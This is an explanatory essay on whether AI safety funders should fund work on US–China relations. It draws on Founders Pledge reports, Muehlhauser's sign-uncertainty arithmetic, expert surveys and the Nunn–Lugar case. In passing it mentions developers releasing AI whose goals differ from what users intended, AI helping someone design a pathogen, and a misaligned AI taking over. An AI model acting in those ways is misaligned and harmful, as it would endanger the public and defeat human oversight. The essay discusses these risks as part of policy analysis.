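# Should AI Safety Funders Try to Shape Great Power Relations?

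## What the question is and why it arises

An AI safety funder is a foundation, fund or donor adviser that gives money to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. A great power is a state strong enough to shape the security of the whole international system. For AI, this mainly means the United States and China, and sometimes Russia. A funder with a fixed sum has to choose how much to spend on research to make AI systems safer, on better law and regulation at home, and on work that changes how rival governments treat each other.

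Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends four areas for funding in *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*: making societies more resilient, improving the capacity of governments, coordinating the major players, and technical safety research. The third area competes with the rest for funds, but it also affects what they can achieve. A safety technique helps only if developers use it, and a company or government that expects a rival to pull ahead has a reason to skip it. Domestic rules are vulnerable too, because opponents can argue that caution hands the lead to the other side. Rivalry could therefore undo much of what the other grants achieve. Funders disagree about whether they can reduce that rivalry and whether trying would make things better.

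### How rivalry raises the risk

The central mechanism is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. In a report on unofficial diplomacy for Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl describes how leaders who feel insecure build up their forces. Their rivals suspect an offensive purpose and build up in turn, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. Everyone ends up less secure, even though nobody started with hostile intent.

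Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* applies this logic to two imaginary nations. Nation A wants to deploy powerful AI as quickly as possible, while Nation B would rather move slowly and test carefully. Once officials in B suspect that A is close to deploying an unsafe system, they have an incentive to cut their own testing to field something that can rival or stop it. Both nations are then more likely to deploy unsafe AI. The same thing can happen when both start out cautious. If they fail to communicate, each may conclude that the other is rushing and speed up in response.

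Racing here means developing AI faster and with fewer precautions because a rival might get there first. The temptation to race grows with the reward for winning. *AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first team to succeed gets all or most of the benefits, so relaxing precautions can seem worthwhile to a team that thinks it will improve its odds. Not every rivalry has this effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical model of technology races between states, examines when governments deploy a technology before learning how to limit its dangers. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The danger therefore depends partly on how hostile the competitors are, which diplomacy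 might conceivably change.

Secrecy makes all of this worse. Governments hide their progress to protect it, and officials who cannot see how far a rival has come have an incentive to plan for the worst case, in which the rival is already racing ahead. The standard example is the American "missile gap" of the 1950s, when US experts were convinced that the Soviet Union had a stockpile of intercontinental missiles and led a rushed effort to build their own. According to Founders Pledge, American officials learned from a 1961 intelligence estimate that the Soviets had four such missiles when the United States had about forty.

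When President Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons, Soviet officials apparently thought it was a trick. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet biological weapons programme who later defected, wrote that they took continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick, a US Army site in Maryland, as evidence of a hidden offensive effort. The Soviet Union went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. Alibek's account calls for some caution because he was explaining the motives of a programme he had helped to run. Ruhl says only that more contact between experts could "perhaps" have avoided the outcome.

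AI is, if anything, easier to misread than missiles or laboratories. Ruhl points out that satellite images reveal little about software, although the computing hardware behind it may leave detectable traces. The purpose of AI work is also hard to judge. Ruhl gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. This can make the model safer, but it also makes it more useful, so a government's safety programme could speed up capabilities that a rival has good reason to fear.

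Analysts disagree about how far the United States and China are racing to develop AI. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American state-funded broadcaster VOA, describes the two countries as racing to dominate the next generation of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more doubtful. It says that China may not be racing at present, and that the US government has allowed Nvidia to ship H200s, which are powerful AI chips, to China under certain conditions, which a country racing consistently would be unlikely to do. But the paper adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. For funders, a race that has not fully started may be easier to prevent than to stop, but research or advocacy that describes one could help to start it.

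### Two routes to disaster

Great power rivalry could end in catastrophe through an unintended war or an unsafe AI system. A grant that reduces one of these risks may do little to reduce the other.

A war between the United States and China could start by mistake. If their forces were facing each other around Taiwan, commanders on one side might mistake an exercise or a technical fault for the start of an attack. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* names technical accidents and diplomatic misunderstandings as possible causes of war. In 2020, Ruhl reports, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that a US attack in the South China Sea was imminent, and General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, had to assure his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. AI had no role in that scare, but it could make the next one more dangerous by speeding up events. *Non-Great-Power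 Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that less time for human decisions in a crisis raises the risk of inadvertent or premature escalation.

The other route is possible even when relations between the governments are outwardly calm. Developers under pressure to stay ahead shorten their tests and release a system whose goals differ from what its users intended, or one that helps an outsider design a pathogen.

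The word "escalation" can blur this distinction because it may mean either a jump to a more dangerous level of conflict within a crisis, over hours or days, or a gradual arms build-up over years. A telephone line between defence ministries is a tool for managing the first but has no obvious effect on the second.

The two routes sometimes meet. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of great power conflict. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Hendrycks has also argued that trying to strangle China's AI progress might prompt an attempt to seize Taiwan's chip plants. History gives this worry some support, since arms races within an existing rivalry are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which reports that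 correlation, also considers the arms racing that smaller wars may set off. It judges the resulting rise in the chance of great power conflict plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest, partly because it is unclear whether the current competition is a real arms race or ordinary military modernisation.

### How much of the danger comes from rivalry

The broadest attempt to map these effects for donors is the *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, which the charity Founders Pledge published with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It identifies seven effects of technology competition on catastrophic risk, grouped by whether competition can raise the risk of war, raise the risk of accidents, or cause dangerous technologies to proliferate. Proliferation can outlast the rivalry, since a tool that one government builds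 to beat another may later reach a third state or a terrorist group.

Founders Pledge and CIGI say little is known about the size of these effects, and for some they are unsure whether more competition does harm or good. One reason is that a slower contest might also delay defensive technologies that would make war less destructive. They still conclude that, for most of the pathways, more intense competition probably raises catastrophic risk. They find little philanthropic money aimed at the problem, although many donors and think tanks work on national competitiveness. Their biggest concern is tractability, or whether effort can achieve anything, because states have strong incentives to compete and people inside those states have incentives to encourage them.

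Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict report* for Founders Pledge starts with war and treats AI as one of several technologies that conflict could make more dangerous. Clare calls great power conflict a "risk factor", meaning that it makes many other disasters more likely. He puts the chance of a major war in the next 100 years, at least as large as the Second World War, at about one in three. To get this figure, he combined three models, weighting each by his own judgement of how well it explains the evidence. The first uses the historical rate of roughly two major wars a century. The second assumes a war of some size about every two years, with most of them small and a few enormously deadly. The third assumes that the danger has been considerably lower since 1945.

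The final figure depends heavily on the weights given to the different models. If major wars arrived at random at the historical rate, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 86%. Clare also lists scenarios in which economic growth suddenly accelerates as a subject for future research, and a breakthrough in AI could cause such growth. An AI safety funder should probably treat "one in three" as a reason to take war seriously, without relying on the exact number.

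His account of how conflict leads to catastrophe is more useful for choosing grants. He traces five pathways:

- disasters that global cooperation would otherwise have mitigated
- a technological disaster
- nuclear war
- a totalitarian regime that becomes permanent
- a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster

The first two can happen without a missile launch, and in Clare's model most of the risk comes from failed cooperation and from emerging technologies such as advanced AI. The model's probabilities are subjective, and Clare calls his conclusions tentative. If he is right, a funder who thinks only about preventing war overlooks most of the risk. Clare adds that grants in this field often carry large downside risks, so he looks for those with the least potential for harm.

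### Who pays, and for what

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best-known large funder in AI safety. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A funder of that size can fund whole research programmes for years.

Donor advisers and pooled funds, such as Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, direct other people's money. Pooling lets donors without their own staff support specialised work. Founders Pledge, for example, brought together a group of donors and its own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund to pay the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, for policy work and unofficial US–China dialogues on frontier AI.

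Wealthy individuals, such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also give directly. They can move quickly because they don't need a committee's approval.

RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) lists all these kinds of funder among the backers of the initiative behind it. RAND is an American research institute with long-standing ties to the US military. AI safety money therefore already funds work on great power relations, and a funder who stays out leaves that work to others.

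Much of what such money can fund is dialogue. Diplomats call official negotiations between governments Track 1. Track 2 is unofficial exchange among scientists, other experts and former officials, and Track 1.5 is a mixture that includes some serving officials. Ruhl warns that the boundary between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is blurry, because participants in supposedly private meetings often brief their governments before and after. A private donor can pay for a Track 2 meeting outright, but can influence Track 1 only indirectly.

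Some grants aim to bring about specific arrangements between governments, such as hotlines and confidence-building measures. A hotline is a dedicated link that lets governments reach each other quickly in a crisis; the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is a similar arrangement. A confidence-building measure is a limited step that makes a state's conduct easier for a rival to interpret, such as advance notice of a test or a shared definition. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, have used their dialogue to reach a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy". Supporters describe dialogues, hotlines and confidence-building measures as neutral, meaning that they lower a shared risk without improving one state's position against the other.

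Other work is openly about who is ahead. Export controls are legal limits on selling goods abroad, and in the AI contest they apply mainly to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The first big American package of controls reached beyond US borders and, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts it, drew Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly" into the competition. Only governments can impose such controls, but funders can pay for research and advocacy aimed at tightening or loosening them. Funders can also pay for work on verification, the methods any treaty limiting AI would need for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement.

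### Four positions

Funders and their advisers have four main answers to the grantmaker's choice.

- Stay out of great power relations, and spend the money on work with effects that are easier to predict.
- Fund only neutral measures, such as dialogues and crisis channels, that lower the danger for both sides and favour neither.
- Help one side, in practice the United States and its allies, to gain or keep a lead, so that the more trusted developer sets the terms on which powerful AI arrives.
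- Work for limits on AI development that bind both sides, with enough verification that neither has to rely on the other's word.

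## The case for staying out of great power relations

A funder can accept that great power rivalry is dangerous and still decide not to fund work on it. Some funders doubt that they could change how Washington and Beijing treat each other. A more serious worry is that they might change it in a way that makes the world more dangerous.

### When reaching the goal might do harm

In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that it was hard to find "intermediate goals" that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. For many candidates, his team did not know whether success would be good or bad for society in the long run, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". This is different from a problem of tractability, because a funder could be confident that governments would sign a treaty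 and still doubt that it would make anyone safer.

One of his examples already involves rival states. Tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach to technology.

Pursuing many goals in US-China relations could either reduce or increase the risks from AI. Slowing Chinese AI development could give careful developers more time, or it could persuade Beijing to take more risks to catch up. Warmer relations could make a safety agreement possible, but they could also revive the trade in chips and research that speeds the development of dangerous systems.

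Muehlhauser illustrated how this doubt affects expected value with a hypothetical $1 million grant. Suppose the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. Now suppose it has the same chance of success, but a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. The risk of harm halves the grant's expected value, even though the grant is twice as likely to do good as harm.

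If the chance of benefit in this example stays at 40%, the grant's expected value is 40 minus the product of the probability and size of the harm. It falls to zero when that product reaches 40.

| Chance of harm | Size of harm (units) | Expected value (units) | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 40 | $25,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | about $33,000 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 100 | 10 | $100,000 |
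| 40% | 100 | 0 | no net benefit |
| 20% | 200 | 0 | no net benefit |
| 10% | 400 | 0 | no net benefit |
| 1% | 4,000 | 0 | no net benefit |

A sensible funder would reject the grant well before its expected net benefit fell to zero, because the money has other uses. If another grant reliably buys a unit of benefit for $40,000, the risky grant has to produce at least 25 units to match it. A 15% chance of an equally large harm is enough to reduce its expected net benefit to that level.

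The last row of the table matters most for great power relations, where the worst outcome is a major war. A 1% chance of contributing to a harm forty times as large as the hoped-for benefit cancels the grant's entire value, and no grantmaker can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.2% chance. But the same reasoning applies to small chances of a very large benefit. Grants that might help cause a war are often the kind that might help prevent one, and a funder who counts only the possible harms will reject everything in the field.

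Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether an effect would be good or bad, often reduced the expected value of a goal by enough for Open Philanthropy not to prioritise it. He did not argue for complete abstention, and his team still paid for training and advice for governments on subjects that included great power technology competition, partly through grants to think tanks in Washington. He reported meeting sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical research on AI alignment, so a cautious funder could fund those areas instead. Grants on great power relations can also draw political attacks that damage a funder's other work.

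### What specialists have thought

If specialists agreed on which goals were good, a funder could rely on their judgement. Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey partly to find out whether they did. For Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), Max Räuker and Michael Aird contacted 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about the long-term governance of AI, and 107 replied. Räuker and Aird asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, what their overall plan for managing advanced AI was, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

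Two years after Muehlhauser's statement, people close to the largest funder were still trying to work out which goals deserved money. According to the survey announcement, Rethink Priorities ran the survey because it thought "limited strategic clarity" was holding the field back. The announcement doesn't include ratings for individual goals. Räuker and Aird put the results in a separate summary, with conditions on how readers may share it, so the announcement doesn't show how far respondents disagreed about the balance between the United States and China.

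The replies date from October and November 2022. In a later comment, a member of the survey team regretted collecting them before ChatGPT and the political openings that followed, and warned that the results might now seem to have odd omissions. The replies are best read as a record of what one community thought then.

Newer evidence of opinion gives less support to staying out. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026 and agreed to share their answers. The organisers asked them which sub-fields, up to three out of 14, most needed significantly more resources. China–US relations were in the top tier, alongside advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth.

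A funder should be careful with this result. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, shown them memos from prominent members of the same circle, and then reported their agreement as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the effect was real. The question was about where extra resources should go, so technical research may have ranked low only because it already has plenty. A respondent can also believe that China–US relations need more money without knowing which grants would improve them.

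### Strong motives and large budgets

Donors may be unable to achieve even a goal that is clearly good. The incentives to compete that worry Founders Pledge are easy to see in American politics. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that President Trump, in a speech about the country's goal to "dominate the future", said "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period". It also cited a survey in which 30% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats thought China was ahead in AI. A president who believes his country must win has little reason to listen to a foundation that recommends restraint, especially when many voters think China is ahead.

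Doubts that anyone can manage the competition are not new. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers rated the importance of "reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" at 1.77 out of 3 on average, well below the other governance problems on the list. The American public rated it 2.52. The paper suggests that the question's wording may explain the researchers' low score, because they may have believed the risks were real but doubted that technology companies and governments could "carefully manage" them.

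Foreign policy experts are not much more hopeful. In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 of them what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the respondents saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement on AI. Brandt and Segal call it "a dim prospect" given the state of relations.

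One can reply that a motive to compete need not lead to every form of reckless competition. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten Americans consider it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, while 22% consider it not too important or not important at all. Politicians therefore have some room to slow down or cooperate. Domestic policy, the usual alternative for funders who avoid diplomacy, is also not obviously easier. Only 5% of the experts in the CFR survey expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, so if poor odds are a reason to avoid diplomacy, they are also a reason to avoid much domestic policy.

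Another reason for doubt is that donors cannot compete with governments on spending. According to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025), four funders launched a joint fund with $10.2 million to spend on nuclear risk over two years. They included Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grantmaking foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment. In 1991, Congress committed $400 million to a single new programme for securing Soviet weapons, about forty times as much before adjusting for inflation.

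But the programme Congress funded in 1991 is also the standard example of donors influencing a government that had far more money than they did.

### Nunn–Lugar and what the grants bought

The Nunn–Lugar programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, used American money to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Its origins go back about nine years before the law that established it. Muehlhauser opened his 2020 statement with the programme.

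David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who had moved into policy, became president of the Carnegie Corporation in 1982. He hired Jane Wales, an arms control expert who had served in the Carter administration, and they started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012), the programme funded work on arms control, supported cooperation between Americans and Soviets, and strengthened American institutions that studied these questions.

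*Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, an account of the people behind Nunn–Lugar, describes a joint group on crisis prevention that met twice a year, once in each country. Younger scholars travelled between the two countries to prepare. Hamburg also introduced independent experts to members of Congress from both parties. He eventually sat on a small committee on weapons proliferation with Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

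In August 1991 plotters in Moscow held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, under house arrest for three days. The coup failed, but it raised the question of who would control more than 27,000 nuclear weapons if the country broke apart. Senator Sam Nunn visited Moscow around this time and came home alarmed. He and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed that the United States pay to secure the weapons and send humanitarian aid. Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, the White House gave little support, and Nunn and Aspin had to withdraw the plan.

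Meanwhile Ashton Carter and other experts, with money from the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a Harvard report on what could happen to the arsenal as the state disintegrated. Hamburg arranged for Carter to brief Nunn and Lugar, and Carter stayed afterwards to draft a bill with three Senate aides. On 21 November he presented the findings to a larger group of senators over breakfast. Within a few weeks the Senate passed the Nunn–Lugar Act by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

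According to Open Philanthropy, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,616 nuclear warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles by 2013. Gloria Duffy, who helped to run it in its early years, put the number of warheads at over 11,000 in a 2018 speech. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory.

A funder deciding whether to imitate Carnegie needs to know what these grants achieved that would not have happened without them. Soskis (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Nunn-Lugar Report* and found reasons both to credit the foundations and to discount their role.

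The strongest evidence that the research influenced Congress is the failure of Nunn and Aspin's earlier plan. Only weeks after it collapsed, Congress passed a law with many of the same provisions. In between, senators heard Carter's briefing, and several who had opposed the first attempt changed their position. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and others. Some accounts treat the failed bill as a "control" that shows what happened without the research.

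It is a poor control, because other things changed too. Nunn had gained a Republican partner. After the aid proposal failed, the sponsors could present the plan as security policy. Soviet analysts had come to Washington to ask for help with storing and dismantling the weapons, and Soskis cites a doctoral dissertation that credits these visitors more than anyone else for the sense of urgency. The senators had also been worried about loose weapons before they saw the report. Carter himself later wrote, with William Perry, that Nunn, Lugar and their aides were already working on a similar plan when he briefed them.

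Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. On that reading, the grants mainly sped up the law. If it would otherwise have passed a year later, the foundations can claim credit for one year of better security for thousands of weapons, but not for all 7,616 warheads. That year could still have mattered a great deal, because the Soviet state was dissolving at the time. Soskis also leaves open whether the Harvard experts could have done the research with their universities' money, and he had not established how much Carnegie and MacArthur spent on the field, so nobody can calculate the return. Much of the testimony comes from the foundation and from people who took part, who have reasons to remember their own contribution favorably.

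Even with these caveats, Nunn–Lugar weakens the claim that donors are too small to matter. When senators wanted to act, the foundations supplied a detailed plan and people the senators already trusted. They did not have to outspend the government or change its basic interests.

The Nunn–Lugar case is less helpful on other points. Grantmakers remember it because it succeeded, and a fair estimate of the odds of success would have to include all the nuclear grants of the 1980s that led nowhere. The Soviet Union was also falling apart and wanted American help, whereas China is a confident rival that has not asked for any. Muehlhauser said he was using Nunn–Lugar only as an example of technology governance with a large impact, and was not suggesting that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons or that AI arms control was urgent.

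The most important difference is how sure funders can be that their influence would do good. Hardly anyone in either country stood to gain if terrorists obtained a warhead, so the foundations' goal was good for both sides, even though some senators saw the first plan as charity for an enemy. A funder who wants to change how fast China develops AI, or how much the United States restrains itself, has no such assurance. Nunn–Lugar is therefore good evidence that donors can influence great powers, but it does little to address the fear that they will do so in the wrong direction.

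### The lack of China expertise

The argument from ignorance depends on who works for the funder. A foundation that specialises in AI safety may have staff who can find the flaw in a machine-learning experiment but nobody who reads Chinese. Its staff may not know whether a professor at a dialogue has any influence in government, or whether an official's speech announces a new policy or repeats an old slogan. They will then depend on grantees to tell them how well the grants are going, and grantees have an incentive to report success because they want more funding.

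Sign uncertainty is worse when the funder lacks expertise. In Muehlhauser's example, the funder knows that the chance of harm is 20%. A funder who knows little about Chinese politics might put it at 5% when a specialist would say 30%, and so value the grant at 35 units instead of 10.

One reply is that funders can pay for expertise they lack, as Carnegie did. Hamburg had trained as a psychiatrist, though he had some experience of talks between American and Soviet scientists through a Pugwash conference in 1978. He filled the gaps in his knowledge by hiring Wales and paying specialists at several institutions.

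But Carnegie's network had nine years to develop before the coup, and an AI safety funder may have less time. The 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033. A network started in late 2026 that took as long to develop as Carnegie's would be ready in late 2035, after that date. Attendees who wrote memos for the same summit broadly agreed that the field lacks talented people more than money. A new funder may end up competing for the few specialists already working in the area.

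A funder without China expertise can still give through a pooled fund or adviser that has it. Choosing a good one takes some knowledge, but much less than choosing each grant. Lack of expertise is a strong reason for a foundation not to design its own diplomacy, but a much weaker reason not to fund people who know the field.

### Whether a funder can really stay out

Critics of abstention point out that if AI safety funders leave the debate, the people who remain may care more about national advantage than about preventing catastrophe. Officials will still make decisions about chips, military AI and crisis communications, but with less advice from people whose main concern is safety.

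This reply is correct, but it does not change Muehlhauser's arithmetic. The +100 and −100 in his example already measure the difference between making the grant and not making it. If the world without the grant is dangerous, the benefit may be larger or more likely, and the funder should raise the corresponding estimate. But the danger does not justify a grant with a negative expected value, because a grant can make a dangerous situation worse.

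The reply does refute the idea that a funder can avoid responsibility for harm by doing nothing. Muehlhauser's argument does not rely on the feeling some people have that they are more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. He described it as ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a harm counts the same whether it results from a grant or from the lack of one.

Staying out is also harder than it sounds. A funder who avoids diplomacy but supports stricter AI laws at home may still shift the balance between the great powers, as Muehlhauser's own example of regulation shows. A grant for technical safety research can do the same if it produces a technique, such as training on human feedback, that also makes models more useful.

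These grants differ from direct work on great power relations only in degree. Suppose a grant for domestic regulation has the same 40% chance of 100 units of benefit, and a 10% chance of doing equal harm through its effect on rivals. Its expected value is 30 units, compared with 20 for the riskier grant in Muehlhauser's example. A funder who compares grants this way might still give nothing to work on great power relations, but the decision would depend on the estimates. A rule that excludes the subject in advance saves the effort of making those estimates. That is a real advantage for a fund with two or three staff, but the rule is harder to justify for one that spends hundreds of millions of dollars.

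### Whether research can settle the sign

If funders don't know which goals are good, they could pay people to find out. Muehlhauser's team did this. In 2020, one of its priorities was research on which intermediate goals would have a positive effect.

His example offers a way to estimate what such research is worth. The grant has a 40% chance of benefit and a 20% chance of harm, which gives it an expected value of 20 units. If a study could identify every case in which the grant would do harm, the funder would refuse it in those cases and the expected value would return to 40. The study would therefore be worth up to 20 units, as much as the grant itself. It could also guide other grants and funders, which would spread the cost.

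Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study catches only half of the harmful cases and leads the funder to reject a quarter of the good ones. The expected benefit is now 30 units and the expected harm is 10, which leaves 20, the same as without the study, although the funder keeps its money in the cases it turns down. Research is worth buying only if it separates good grants from bad ones fairly well, rather than making the funder more nervous about all of them.

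Research has so far explained the disagreement more than it has resolved it. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, argues that the policy objectives worth pursuing depend greatly on a person's "strategic vision", meaning a high-level view of how the world could safely reach powerful AI. It considers three dangers: misaligned AI taking over, wars that result from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. A measure can reduce one of these dangers while increasing another. For example, an agreement that left a few governments in charge of all advanced AI might make war between them less likely but concentrated power more likely. Even with better evidence about the agreement's effects, a funder would still have to decide which danger to worry about more.

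Other disagreements are about facts that nobody can check yet. In the CFR survey, 46% of the experts expected a few actors to control frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop it. An arrangement between Washington and Beijing could cover most of the danger if only a few actors control frontier AI, but would miss much of it if dozens can develop it. Funders have to choose grants before anyone knows which forecast is right.

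Research on more modest questions is more likely to succeed. Researchers can study whether governments used their hotlines in past crises, how rivals responded to earlier export controls, and whether unofficial talks led to anything that officials later adopted. The answers would not settle whether work on great power relations as a whole helps or harms, but they could reduce that uncertainty enough for a particular grant to meet a funder's threshold. More than 70% of the CFR respondents thought that a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change in how governments handle the technology. If they are right, an opportunity to influence policy could come as suddenly as it did in 1991, and a funder who had waited until then to start research would have little to offer officials who wanted a plan.

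## The case for funding only neutral measures

A funder who is unsure whether trying to shape great power relations would do good or harm can still work in the area by funding only neutral measures, which should make the world safer whichever country is ahead in AI. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* is based on the view that cooperation between great powers is "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology". It funds unofficial dialogues between rival states and work on confidence-building measures for military AI.

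### Why it might not matter who is ahead

Rivals can share an interest in avoiding disaster even while each wants to win. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as an example of a leading state sharing technology out of self-interest. An accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans no matter which country had more warheads, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

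Supporters of neutral measures apply the same reasoning to AI. An autonomous system that accidentally shut down a hospital could start a crisis whether American models were a year ahead of Chinese ones or a year behind, and a prompt warning would help both governments. Even leaders who want to win can accept neutral measures. VOA reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, yet his government agreed to set up the incident channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik, also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

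Two hypothetical grants show why neutral measures appeal to a funder who is unsure whether an American lead would make the world safer. The first helps the United States pull ahead, producing 100 units of benefit if the lead makes the world safer and 100 units of harm if it makes the world more dangerous. If the funder is 60% confident that the lead makes the world safer, the grant's expected benefit is 60 − 40 = 20 units. At 50% confidence it is zero, and at 40% it is −20 units. The second grant pays for a crisis channel with a 20% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and an 80% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected benefit is 20 units at all three levels of confidence.

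The main attraction of this position is that the funder no longer has to judge who should win, though it still has to estimate whether the channel will work. This advantage depends on the channel actually being neutral.

### From the meeting room to the government

Advocates of unofficial diplomacy often say that it builds trust or finds common ground, without explaining how talking changes what a state does. Christian Ruhl tried to explain this for Founders Pledge. His *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* draws on the history of such dialogues and on interviews with organisers, participants and officials, and describes seven ways that a dialogue could matter. In nearly all of them, a participant has to reach someone who makes decisions. Ruhl therefore recommends against funding dialogues that have no connection to policymaking.

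The most familiar of the seven is the exchange of information, along with the trust that makes it believable. An American scientist might come home from Beijing and tell officials what her Chinese colleagues said about their plans. Intelligence analysts would compare her account with other evidence, such as purchases of AI chips. If the evidence supported her account, the government would understand its rival more accurately and have less reason to plan for the worst. She could also learn things nobody meant to reveal. For example, if the Chinese delegation ignored its own most safety-minded scientist, she would have a clue about how much influence that scientist had.

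This chain is most likely to fail when the analysts decide whether to believe her. At one dialogue on nuclear weapons, Chinese delegates said their country would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, but Ruhl warns that nobody can take such assurances at face value. He also declines to rely on the popular theory that contact between groups reduces hostility. A review of many studies found a modest negative correlation between contact and prejudice (about −0.2), but the theory grew out of research on racial prejudice in settings such as student housing. It is unclear how a change in one delegate's feelings would change a state's policy.

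Unofficial experts can also do work that diplomats have no time for. Ruhl calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", by analogy with lobbyists who give sympathetic legislators free research and drafting. The new incident channel could benefit from this help. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

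Experts can draft solutions to problems like these and hand them to negotiators. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent forum to agree on definitions, share routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents. They base it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, an existing arrangement for talks about safety at sea. But funding this work helps only if officials already want a deal. Otherwise, the drafts go unused.

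Dialogues train people as well as produce documents. Western governments have few staff who understand AI, and even fewer who also understand China. Someone who has spent years in these meetings might later take a government job and recognise that an alarming Chinese statement is routine. This route is slow, and it depends on appointments that no funder controls. A new administration may pass over the expert, or hire her too late to influence an important decision. Ruhl adds that dialogues can raise one group of experts above the rest of the field, so he advises funders to support people with a range of views.

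When official talks are possible, an unofficial meeting can prepare for them. Suppose American officials want to propose that both countries report certain AI accidents, but fear a public refusal. They can ask a retired general to suggest the idea at a dialogue. If the Chinese participants dislike it, neither government has lost face, and if they show interest, diplomats can propose it formally. But an encouraging reply may be only a participant's personal opinion. Ruhl also warns that a badly run dialogue can interfere with official diplomacy, and advises organisers to keep governments informed.

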